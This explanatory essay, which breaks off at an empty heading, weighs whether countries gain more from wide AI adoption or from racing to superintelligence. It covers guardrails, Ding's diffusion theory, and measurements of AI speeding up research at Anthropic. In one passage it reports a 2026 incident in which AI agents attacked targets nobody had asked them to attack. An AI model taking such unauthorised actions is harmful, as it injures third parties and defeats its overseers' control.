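# Adoption or superintelligence: how countries compete in AI, and whether guardrails slow adoption

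## What are the two strategies, and what counts as a guardrail?

Countries, above all the United States and China, now compete in artificial intelligence (AI) for wealth and military power. Governments have limited money, talent, electricity and political attention, so they have to choose what to put first. An adoption-first strategy gives priority to helping firms, hospitals, ministries and armed forces use existing AI widely and quickly. A superintelligence-first strategy gives priority to helping companies build the most powerful AI, stronger than any that exists today, before rivals do.

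Most governments do some of both, but the sums are large enough that it matters which they emphasise. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were on course to put about $650 billion into AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Asia Times, while Alibaba, the most ambitious Chinese investor, had committed about $53 billion over three years. Part of this money serves both aims, since the same data centre can train new models or run existing ones for customers. Wide use also requires more than data centres, and *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, emphasises education, workforce training and modernising institutions.

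Political attention may be the hardest of these resources to expand. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, pointed out that policymakers could in theory address both superintelligence and the everyday problems of AI, but that limited attention and political capital often make them choose. He was writing about AI's risks rather than competition with China, but the same constraint applies to both.

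### The vocabulary

Adoption is regular use of AI in real work. A bank has adopted AI if its fraud team relies on a chatbot every day, but not if twenty employees have only tried one for a month. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy or organisation over time. The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given moment, and also the work of building them.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, a New York Times podcast episode from March 2025, describes AGI as a system that can "beat humans at almost any cognitive task". *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by the defence analysts Kahl and Mitre, sets a higher bar, describing a system that could "outthink the smartest humans". The Chinese term translates more directly as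 "general-purpose artificial intelligence", according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, and it suggests broad application more than a rival to the human mind. This is close to the economists' idea of a general-purpose technology, one that improves over time and finds uses in most industries, as electricity did. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in almost every field, which puts it beyond AGI on any of these definitions.

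A guardrail is a law, test, standard or built-in limit meant to keep AI safe or lawful. The word covers two quite different kinds of rule, and much of the confusion about guardrails comes from failing to distinguish them.

A use guardrail governs how people deploy an existing AI system. President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI set such rules for American defence and intelligence agencies. The agencies had to test systems and respect certain prohibitions, including, as Breaking Defense (2024) reported, a ban on letting algorithms rather than humans decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

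A development guardrail governs the building or release of more powerful systems. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, proposed a law with several such guardrails in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would have to assess risks and submit to outside testing and audits. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, and speed limits would prevent AI from taking over the whole job of building its successors. Companies can also limit themselves. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of making a model, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage about the delay in full.

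Testing can be either a development guardrail or a use guardrail. If a government forbids a company to release a model until an outside laboratory has checked whether the model helps people make biological weapons, that is a development guardrail. If a hospital checks whether the same model reads its own patients' scans correctly, that is a use guardrail.

The two kinds affect adoption differently. A use guardrail applies to the adopter. It requires time and paperwork from the hospital, but it gives the doctors information they may want before they rely on the system. A development guardrail applies to the developer and first delays something that nobody is using yet. It affects adopters only later, and only to the extent that they needed the newest model.

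A country can have either kind without the other. The voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with leading AI companies in 2023 applied only to models more powerful than those on the market at the time. O'Shaughnessy complained that they therefore did little about the reliability of the products the companies were selling. A person can also want more of one kind and less of the other. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei called for compulsory tests of the largest models for four specific dangers, modeled on aviation safety, with a government power to block release. He also worried there that regulation would hold back the benefits of AI further downstream, in fields such as medicine, where a drug typically takes seven to eight years to be approved. Drug approval regulates what AI helps to make rather than AI itself, but the delay affects users in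 much the same way. Amodei sells frontier models and has an interest in how governments regulate them, but his distinction is still useful.

### How AI came to look like a race

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In a critical account of what followed, Transformer argues that technology companies promoted the race because it benefited them. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. In 2021, a national commission led by former Google head Eric Schmidt called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter export controls. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips.

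After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, three ideas that gave the AI race a finish line spread among American officials. "Short timelines" meant that AGI was only a few years away, "fast takeoff" meant that it would arrive suddenly, and "decisive strategic advantage" meant a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. The last phrase goes back to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as the China analyst Dan Wang recalled in a letter that the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes. Short timelines make the contest urgent, a fast takeoff turns a lead of a few months into a gap that nobody can close in time, and a decisive advantage makes the gap permanent. Anyone who accepts all three ideas will conclude that the first builder wins everything. Without the fast takeoff or the decisive advantage, coming second matters much less.

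How far this reasoning drove policy is less clear than the critics suggest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters as writing that Biden's senior officials privately tied every move to keeping China from getting to AI first. But Ben Buchanan, who worked on the chip controls in that White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that the controls made sense without any assumption about AGI. He said officials justified them by the chips' existing uses in nuclear weapons and codebreaking. He also held that computing power was central to the contest, so both accounts can be largely right.

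On 20 January 2025 Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. On the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning. David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, took R1 as proof that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to drop an order that "hamstrung American AI companies". A few weeks later, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance tried to move the international conversation "from safety to opportunity", as White House science adviser Michael Kratsios put it in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). R1 also gave a reason to doubt that the first country to reach superintelligence would keep its advantage, because a follower with fewer advanced chips had nearly caught up.

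During the summer of 2025, support grew for the counter-claim that the race, if there was one, was about use. CNAS argued in July that victory would not come from American models beating DeepSeek's on benchmarks, and that countries able to put inventions into widespread use would gain most in the long run. Kahl and Mitre counted at least five races with China, including races to bring AI into national security organisations and into the economy. In an August essay for The New York Times, Schmidt, who had chaired the 2021 commission, and Selina Xu worried that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI was "bypassing crucial opportunities to use the technology that already exists" (quoted in the blog New Savanna, 2025).

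Other writers doubt that China is in the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China is not obviously acting, at least in public, as if it means to reach superintelligence first, but that American talk of a race could push it to try. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a tool, not to achieve AGI (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). On this view, the race to build AGI is mostly between American companies.

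Despite this, the language is still in use. In September 2026 Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) collects this remark and several others like it.

### Two separate disputes

One dispute is over whether a country gains more from using AI widely or from leading at the frontier. Much of the dispute depends on questions that nobody can yet answer. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay on the website Kritik Bakis, lists the main ones: whether AI is heading for superintelligence or for something more uneven, how easily rivals can copy a breakthrough, and whether China is really trying to win at the frontier.

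The other dispute is over whether guardrails slow adoption or encourage it by giving people reason to trust AI. A position on one dispute doesn't commit anyone to a position on the other, and all four combinations have defenders, though some only roughly hold the position.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prioritizes frontier AI and treats guardrails mainly as an obstacle. In April 2026, speaking about Anthropic's Mythos model, he said advances were so steep that anyone who fell behind would find it "very difficult to catch up" (The Star, *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*, 2026). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticizes this position, explains that if winning depends on reaching frontier capabilities first and locking in the lead, any rule that slows domestic developers is a danger. Bessent is still open to some rules. In May he was in Beijing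 discussing a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, though he insisted that the United States did not want to "stifle innovation" (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026).

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also wanted to hold the American lead at the frontier, but he thought guardrails would speed up adoption. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024), he told an audience of officers that "uncertainty breeds caution", meaning that people who doubt a system is safe are slower to try it. His example was the early railways, where safety standards allowed trains to run faster. He is nearer the middle than Bessent because he warned in the same speech that a country with the best models could still lose to one that deployed its models sooner.

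Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, are the clearest examples of people who put adoption first and see guardrails as a hindrance. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) he measured success by market share. For Sacks, winning means that the world runs on American technology. This kind of adoption is the use of American products abroad, and a country could do well at it while its own factories and hospitals lagged.

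In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) think wide deployment will decide the contest and that it requires safeguards, because workers and consumers who distrust AI will resist it. They draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that great powers gain more from spreading technologies than from chasing small improvements in performance.

These people do not always mean the same thing by "guardrails". Klaassen and McDonald want outside evaluation of AI systems and protection for workers. Sacks was attacking Biden's executive order, which covered both the development and the use of AI. So two people can disagree over whether guardrails slow adoption and both be right about the rules they have in mind.

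### AI in December 2026

Many of these arguments date from 2023 to 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since. In his 2024 speech, Sullivan described a spectrum of expert opinion, from people who expected AI to keep improving exponentially to people who expected a plateau and concluded that applying existing capabilities would matter most. The plateau has not come. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI now did most of the programming at the leading AI companies, though four years earlier it could hardly write a sensible line of code. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that progress has become drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI.

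That counts against Krishnan, who had declared the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong" before the acceleration began. It also weakens O'Shaughnessy's case, which relied in part on the chance that gains from more data and computing power would run out. It does less damage to the argument for adoption in general. CNAS's point about carrying inventions into use does not depend on slow progress, and Buchanan, who has expected rapid progress since about 2020, said he would never advise a nation to stake its whole future on superintelligence. (Nor, he added, would he advise one to give up preeminence in AI.)

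The risks have also become more concrete since Sullivan and Sacks took their positions, when development guardrails were a fairly hypothetical subject. Amodei's case for slowing down rests partly on a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have been of little use, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two would be valuable now.

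The AI gap between the United States and China has stayed narrow in calendar time. Amodei estimated in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Wang wrote in late 2025 that China was behind "but not by years", and that is still true. But when progress speeds up, a gap of the same number of months means a larger difference in what the models can do.

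## Why might using AI widely matter more than building the best model?

A lead of a few months at the frontier is worth a great deal if the country with the best model collects most of the gains. The history of earlier technologies gives some reason to doubt that it would, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the fullest argument from that history. For his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), he studied three industrial revolutions to learn how new technology lets one country overtake another. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) extended the work. Ding concludes that the countries that pulled ahead were those that spread a new technology through their whole economies, whether or not they had invented it.

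His question is narrower than the titles suggest. He wanted to know how, if technology drove Britain's rise, it made Britain the leader in productivity. On a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank on trade policy, he said he was not offering an overarching explanation of why Britain became a great power.

### Two theories of technology and power

The theory Ding argues against holds that countries rise by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries, which scholars call leading sectors. A country makes a breakthrough, its firms earn monopoly profits while the industry is young, and that lead carries over into general economic power. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's book in the IMF's magazine, gives steel, chemicals, motor vehicles, consumer electronics and semiconductors as examples. A country that applied this theory to AI would focus on the frontier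 by funding the best laboratories, recruiting the most brilliant researchers and keeping their results from leaking abroad.

Ding bases his alternative on general-purpose technologies, which improve over time, become useful in most industries, and work together with other inventions. That last trait is one reason they take so long to affect a whole economy. An electric generator did little for a factory until people had built motors for each machine and rearranged the floor around them.

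Leading-sector theorists expect a new technology to do the most good soon after its invention, before its makers face competition, while Ding expects the gains to arrive decades later. Leading-sector theorists think a country pulls ahead at the innovation stage, by making the technology first and keeping rivals out. Ding thinks no country can monopolise a general-purpose technology, and that countries pull ahead by adopting it faster and more thoroughly than their rivals. He also expects growth to come from modest gains in a great many industries, rather than from the handful that leading-sector theorists emphasise.

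If Ding is right, a country's ordinary engineers matter more than its star scientists. He uses the term "skill infrastructure" for the education and training systems that widen the pool of people who can work with a particular technology. A furniture factory in 1900 needed someone who could set up machine tools and adapt them to making chairs, rather than a great inventor. A regional hospital that wants to connect a language model to its patient records needs someone similar today. Standard training also helps, because engineers who learned the same methods can carry them from one firm to the next.

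### Three industrial revolutions

To tell the theories apart, Ding examined when growth came in each revolution, at what stage the winner pulled ahead, and how many industries shared in the growth.

Ding attributes the economic growth from Britain's industrial revolution, which ran from roughly 1780 to 1840, to the spread of iron, machinery and the factory system through many trades. People often focus on cotton instead, and cotton production did surge after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame, two machines for making yarn. But Wellisz reports that textiles account for only a small part of the later growth in productivity, industrial output and income per head. Another review, Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), notes that productivity and industrial output began their steep rise only decades after those inventions. Britain had the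 people to spread the new technologies across trades. Mechanics' institutes held night lectures, and trade associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs.

Between 1870 and 1914 the United States took the lead from Britain. Ding credits this largely to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which let makers of quite different products use the same methods. He told The Wire China that American firms were keener to use their machines, which were not necessarily better or more advanced than anyone else's. Germany looks like the better candidate under the leading-sector theory, because it had outstanding chemists and dominated the chemical industry. But even in chemicals, the United States gained by scaling up basic processes across many industries. Electricity spread with the delay Ding expects. The generator dates from 1871, but American industry did not electrify widely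 until decades later.

The theories' predictions differ most clearly for Japan. From 1960 to 1990 its leading sectors grew faster than America's, and its firms won dominant shares of the markets for consumer electronics and important semiconductor components. Many people expected Japan to become the leading economy. But Japanese businesses, particularly in services, were slower than American ones to use computers, and the gap widened in the 1990s. Japan's productivity stopped catching up with America's. Ding connects this to the much broader base of software engineers and computer scientists in the United States.

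The Japanese case also helps answer an objection to the other two, which is that countries with early monopolies may simply be more likely to spread a technology widely, so the monopoly would explain the change of leadership. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews in the journal Asia Policy with a reply by Ding, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen observe that Japan was dominant but did not achieve wide diffusion, and that the expected change of leadership never came.

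Ding's thesis relied on case studies, and for the book he added a statistical test. It compares skill infrastructure in software engineering with the extent of computerisation across a much wider range of countries than the great powers, to see whether the link between skills and computer use held beyond the United States and Japan. Drezner counts the book's quantitative evidence in its favour. But the test covers only half of the theory, the claim that broad skills help a technology to spread. The other half, the claim that faster spread decides which great power leads, still rests on the three historical cases.

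Ding expects AI to follow the same course. He thinks the economic balance between the United States and China will depend on their success in "diffusing AI throughout their economies over many decades". In his view, leaders in both countries have learned the wrong lesson from the past and treat the contest as a race to make the next discovery. In 2024 he judged that the United States was better placed to build the necessary skills.

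### What the reviewers objected to

Daniel Drezner, a specialist in international politics at Tufts University, finds the history persuasive but thinks the advice lacks substance. He argues that saying general-purpose technologies matter most is little help if people can recognise them only in hindsight. Ding replied that researchers can spot them early, for example by taking the patents that use a technology's vocabulary and counting how many different classes of technology they fall into. Drezner's objection is weaker for AI than for other technologies, since few people on either side of the dispute doubt that AI has uses in most industries. Drezner gives green technology as an example of a possible rival.

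He also thinks the theory is hard to act on, because politicians have little reason to invest in their country's rise if nobody will see it for decades. Ding pointed to the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 American law on semiconductors and research, as the right kind of long-term investment. He added that leaders can at least learn from history what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. Beyond that, he said, his job was to explain how technology affects great powers, and he would leave policy to policymakers.

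Drezner's complaint that the book lacks politics is harder to answer. Wide adoption creates losers as well as winners, and Ding says little about how governments should handle them. In his reply, he suggested that diffusion might struggle for support because its benefits go to a large, scattered group, while backing one key industry benefits a smaller group. For AI, a few frontier companies with a great deal to gain would be up against thousands of clinics and small firms that would each gain a little.

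Wei and Solingen want to know how to recognize good skill infrastructure before seeing whether a technology spreads. Otherwise the theory risks being circular, because analysts could infer good institutions from successful diffusion and then use those institutions to explain it. Ding concedes that he does not specify the exact form of this infrastructure. He says the form has changed from night lectures to computer science degrees, while the function has stayed the same. The statistical test helps somewhat because it treats skills and computer use separately.

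The sharpest dispute concerns Japan. David Kang of the University of Southern California argues that Japan was never likely to catch the United States because it had far fewer people. He also blames a lack of political will. Japan's economy grew by under 1% a year from 1990 to 2019, and at 3% a year it would have reached nearly twice its actual size. Ding answered that the Japanese challenge was real, since in the early 1990s Japan's output per head peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%.

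Those two figures cannot use the same measure. Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, so with 85% of the output per head, its economy would be about 43% as large, not 71%, which probably reflects a strong yen. Kang therefore seems right that Japan could not have matched the American economy in size without about twice the output per head. But population does not explain why Japan's productivity stopped catching up, which is what Ding set out to explain. Kang's point about missing reforms is a stronger competing explanation, since it could account for both the slow growth and the slow uptake of computers.

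Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, points out that governments decide what counts as successful adoption, and that systems which look coherent from a distance often turn out to be patchy and overstated. A ministry that buys a chatbot licence for every employee can report full coverage even if most of them never open it.

### Is AI too fast for the comparison?

Three cases are a small sample, and in all of them the technology spread slowly. AI has spread much faster, at least in some kinds of work. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a program that detects AI-written code to examine contributions to the software site GitHub. In the United States, the AI-written share of contributions rose from nothing in 2020 to about 30% by the end of 2024. American industry took decades to make comparable use of the generator.

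The same research partly supports Ding. In Germany, France, India, Russia and China the share in 2024 was between 12% and 24%, so use of similar tools varied widely between countries. Skills may not be the main reason, because the leading American companies do not offer their models in Russia or China. Use also jumped soon after the release of GitHub Copilot (a coding assistant), ChatGPT and GPT-4, so advances at the frontier were themselves driving adoption. Programming is probably close to a best case for fast adoption. A developer can start using a coding assistant in an afternoon, while a hospital has to decide who may see the data and who is responsible for mistakes.

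A head start matters more when a technology spreads faster. If a technology takes fifty years to spread, a country that gets it one year late misses 2% of that period, compared with 20% if it takes five years. If AI spreads quickly, adoption would still decide the outcome on Ding's account, but a short lead at the frontier would matter more than it did with steam or electricity.

Wei and Solingen raise a more basic doubt when they ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly and drives its own spread by replicating itself. Ordinary engineers are central to Ding's theory because people had to install machine tools. If AI agents can write the software that connects them to a firm's records, a country needs fewer engineers to spread AI, and the quality of the agents matters more. This is now plausible, given Amodei's statement that AI does most of the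 programming at the leading AI companies. A broad pool of skilled people would still help with other work, such as redesigning jobs and noticing when the output is wrong, but it would be a smaller advantage than it was for Britain or the United States.

### The advice to Washington

Michael Horowitz is a political scientist known for a theory of why some armed forces adopt new weapons faster than others, and Lauren Kahn is a defence researcher. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, an essay published in Foreign Affairs in September, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) base a policy on similar history. They reject the familiar claim that the first country to build AGI could end the race by locking everyone else out.

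Those who put adoption first reply that nobody agrees on what counts as AGI. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, found definitions ranging from human-level intelligence, through skill at economically useful thinking, to a new form of superintelligent life. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, likened his company's research to the Manhattan Project, and in August he called AGI "not a useful concept". An essay in Lawfare points out that the US government's AI Action Plan compares the contest to the space race, but a moon landing is a single event that everyone can recognise. The lack of an agreed definition is a good argument against any policy that assumes the first country to reach AGI wins for good. It is a weaker argument against the more modest view that better models are worth having and that a country should try to have them first.

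Horowitz and Kahn also expected AI to improve step by step. They wrote that the best models still had many of the weaknesses models had in 2022, including shallow reasoning and poor long-term memory, and that GPT-5 looked like a normal advance. That part of the essay has held up poorly because progress has sped up so much since.

Their main argument still holds, because it concerns what happens after a breakthrough. Benjamin Franklin showed that lightning was electricity in 1752, but Alessandro Volta's battery did not follow until 1799, and Nikola Tesla's work on alternating current came almost a century later. Most homes did not get power outlets until many years after that. Thousands of people and companies contributed, and none of them captured the world market or stopped the others from inventing. Similarly, the German engineer Nicolaus Otto built the modern combustion engine in 1876,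 yet the most prominent early leader in cars was Ford, an American company whose advantage was in production rather than engines. In both cases, being first did not let anyone shut out rivals. But neither batteries nor engines helped to invent their own successors, so these examples cannot show what would happen with a technology that does.

Horowitz and Kahn think integration is now the bottleneck for AI. They cite estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88% of pilots never reach production, and a forecast by the IT research company Gartner that firms will scrap 40% of their AI agent deployments by 2027. As they say, some of these failures come from poor integration or from aiming AI at the wrong problem, which better models would not fix. But some pilots presumably failed because the models were not good enough, and the percentages do not separate the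 two causes.

The proposals follow from this diagnosis:

- The government should teach AI skills to public employees of all kinds, including the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. American companies were offering agencies their models almost for free, which would make this cheaper.
- It should modernise its computers and data, and will probably need to spend billions of dollars on procurement over a few years, especially at the Pentagon.
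- It should use AI for dull but large tasks such as logistics, predictive maintenance and purchasing paperwork. Success in a big bureaucracy would lower the perceived risk for private firms, and government orders would give companies a reason to build practical products.
- It should expand the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and tools for researchers who lack the means of large companies.

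The United States can prioritize adoption without giving up on AGI. Horowitz and Kahn say officials should keep thinking about AGI, and that some of the best policies for adoption, such as investment in research and electricity, would also bring more advanced systems sooner. They object to pursuing AGI at the expense of near-term use. They acknowledge that China is investing in AGI too, though they think its emphasis is on applying AI. So they disagree with people who put the frontier first about priorities when money or attention runs short, and their essay gives no figure for how to divide either between adoption and AGI.

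Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu had made much the same case in an August 2025 New York Times essay. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a newsletter post from the same day, summed up their message as a call to stop obsessing over AGI. The essay carried extra weight because Schmidt had been associated with the opposing view. In 2020 he and the political scientist Graham Allison co-wrote a paper asking whether China was beating the United States to "AI supremacy", and Drezner names both men as representatives of the view Ding opposes. Even at the start of summer 2025, Schmidt was saying that AI was underhyped.

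By July 2026 Schmidt and Xu had written an essay on the danger that wide use of AI would bring mass unemployment and social unrest, according to *A Tech Turncoat on AI Boom* (2026), a Chief Organizer blog post. They wrote fairly favourably about China's restraint, noting that it had stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles and that its courts had ruled against dismissing workers merely to replace them with AI. Workers displaced by AI are the political losers that Drezner found missing from Ding's book, and a country that wants wide adoption has to deal with them.

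### A worked example

A weaker AI tool can do more for an economy than a stronger one if people use it for more of their work. Suppose Country A's tool saves 40% of the labour on any task where people use it, but they use it on only 5% of the country's work. The total saving is 40% of 5%, or 2% of all labour. Country B's tool saves only 25%, but people use it on 20% of the work, so B saves 5%. To match B with its present tool, A would have to use it on 12.5% of its work, two and a half times as much as now.

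A could improve its tool instead. But if people still use it on 5% of the work, even a perfect tool that removed all the labour from those tasks would save only 5%, which would tie with B. B would save 8% with A's present tool, because the tool would remove 40% of the labour from 20% of the work. Each percentage point of improvement saves four times as much labour in B as in A. So a country that uses AI widely has the most to gain from better models, provided that it can buy or copy them.

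This calculation leaves out the time and money needed to adopt AI, and B probably needs more of both. It has four times as much work to reorganise, and its tool is weaker, so people have to check the output more carefully. If checking used up 10 points of B's 25% saving, its gain would fall from 5% to 3%. Saved labour helps the economy only if people put the time to use, so a country where automation leads to unemployment may see little of its 5%. The calculation also leaves out benefits other than saved labour, such as a new drug that chemists could not have found without AI.

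The calculation also leaves out the link between how good a tool is and how widely it is used, since a more capable tool can usually do more kinds of work. If A's next model saved 50% instead of 40% and could handle enough new tasks to double its share of the work to 10%, A would save 5% overall and catch up with B, even if its people were no more eager to use AI than before.

Finally, the sum counts every hour of work as equal. Suppose A's 5% includes the work of AI researchers and chip designers, while B's 20% is mostly office paperwork. B saves more this year, but A's savings help it build the next tool sooner, and that tool helps it build the one after. A could eventually overtake B.

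## Why might the most powerful AI matter more than wide use?

Unlike engines or generators, AI can already do part of the work of building better versions of itself. The case for prioritizing the most powerful AI starts from this difference, which is also why Country A could eventually overtake Country B in the two-country example.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and soon surpass human intelligence. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI, and *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the present debate back to Good. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic uses the term only for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and says nobody has built one yet.

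The full argument for a superintelligence-first strategy has five steps, and the evidence gets thinner towards the end:

1. AI does a growing share of the work of building AI. Anthropic has measured this in its own laboratory.
2. As a result, AI improves faster. One outside study found this at one company, with wide uncertainty.
3. Faster improvement speeds up the next round, so the gain compounds. This is a forecast.
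4. Rivals cannot copy the results quickly enough to stay close. This is also a forecast, and most of the record so far points the other way.
5. The leader turns the gap into lasting power over everyone else, which would be a decisive strategic advantage. This is a forecast too, and no country has come near it.

### A laboratory can be its own customer

Ding argues that a country gains from a technology by spreading it through many industries. The best reply is that AI research is an industry that produces better AI, and a company can adopt AI there without waiting for anyone else. Claude can speed up Anthropic's research even if no hospital or factory ever buys it. The company still has to reorganise its work around the new tool, as factories did with electric motors, but it is a single organisation and its staff know the tool better than anyone.

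The speed of change inside Anthropic supports this. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80%.

But a laboratory still depends partly on the wider economy, because it has to pay for chips and power. Unless investors or a government cover the whole cost, some of that money has to come from customers, so wide use helps to fund the most powerful AI.

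Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Its research experiments are more informative. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while the code still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

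In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap the work closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

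AI models are still weak at choosing what to work on. Anthropic tested this by collecting 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. A model saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's actual choice was better. Mythos Preview beat the researcher 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Anthropic's best model five months earlier. The improvement is more informative than the 64% itself, because the sample included only human choices that Anthropic already considered poor.

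In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, which Anthropic calls leading, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude was leading 26% of the research in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90%, and it did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

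Those percentages depend on Claude's own ratings. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Claude investigated how people had carried them out, and a separate Claude assigned the levels. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in impressive figures. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, found both marketing and a lot of sincere belief in the June essay. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, says four conditions for models to build improved successors have not been met, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*.

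Even if every figure is right, the share of tasks that Claude leads does not measure how much faster AI is improving. Claude could write all the code at Anthropic without speeding up progress much if writing code was never the slow part.

### How much faster is AI improving?

The best outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and read internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

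Estimates of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models vary widely. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but it thinks other causes had a larger role in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

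Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's public account had also been somewhat more reassuring than its private one. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

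A twofold speed-up is less than many people would expect from the figures on code. In a March poll, Anthropic's research staff guessed that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little faith in a similar survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging their own speed.

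But even a true fourfold gain in people's output would not make progress four times as fast, because experiments take computer time. Suppose a project's time is split evenly between people's work and waiting for experiments. If AI makes the people four times as fast, the project takes 62.5% of the old time (50% plus 12.5%), so research runs 1.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast people would only double the speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If so, METR's later estimate implies a very large gain in people's output.

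### Will the speed-up compound?

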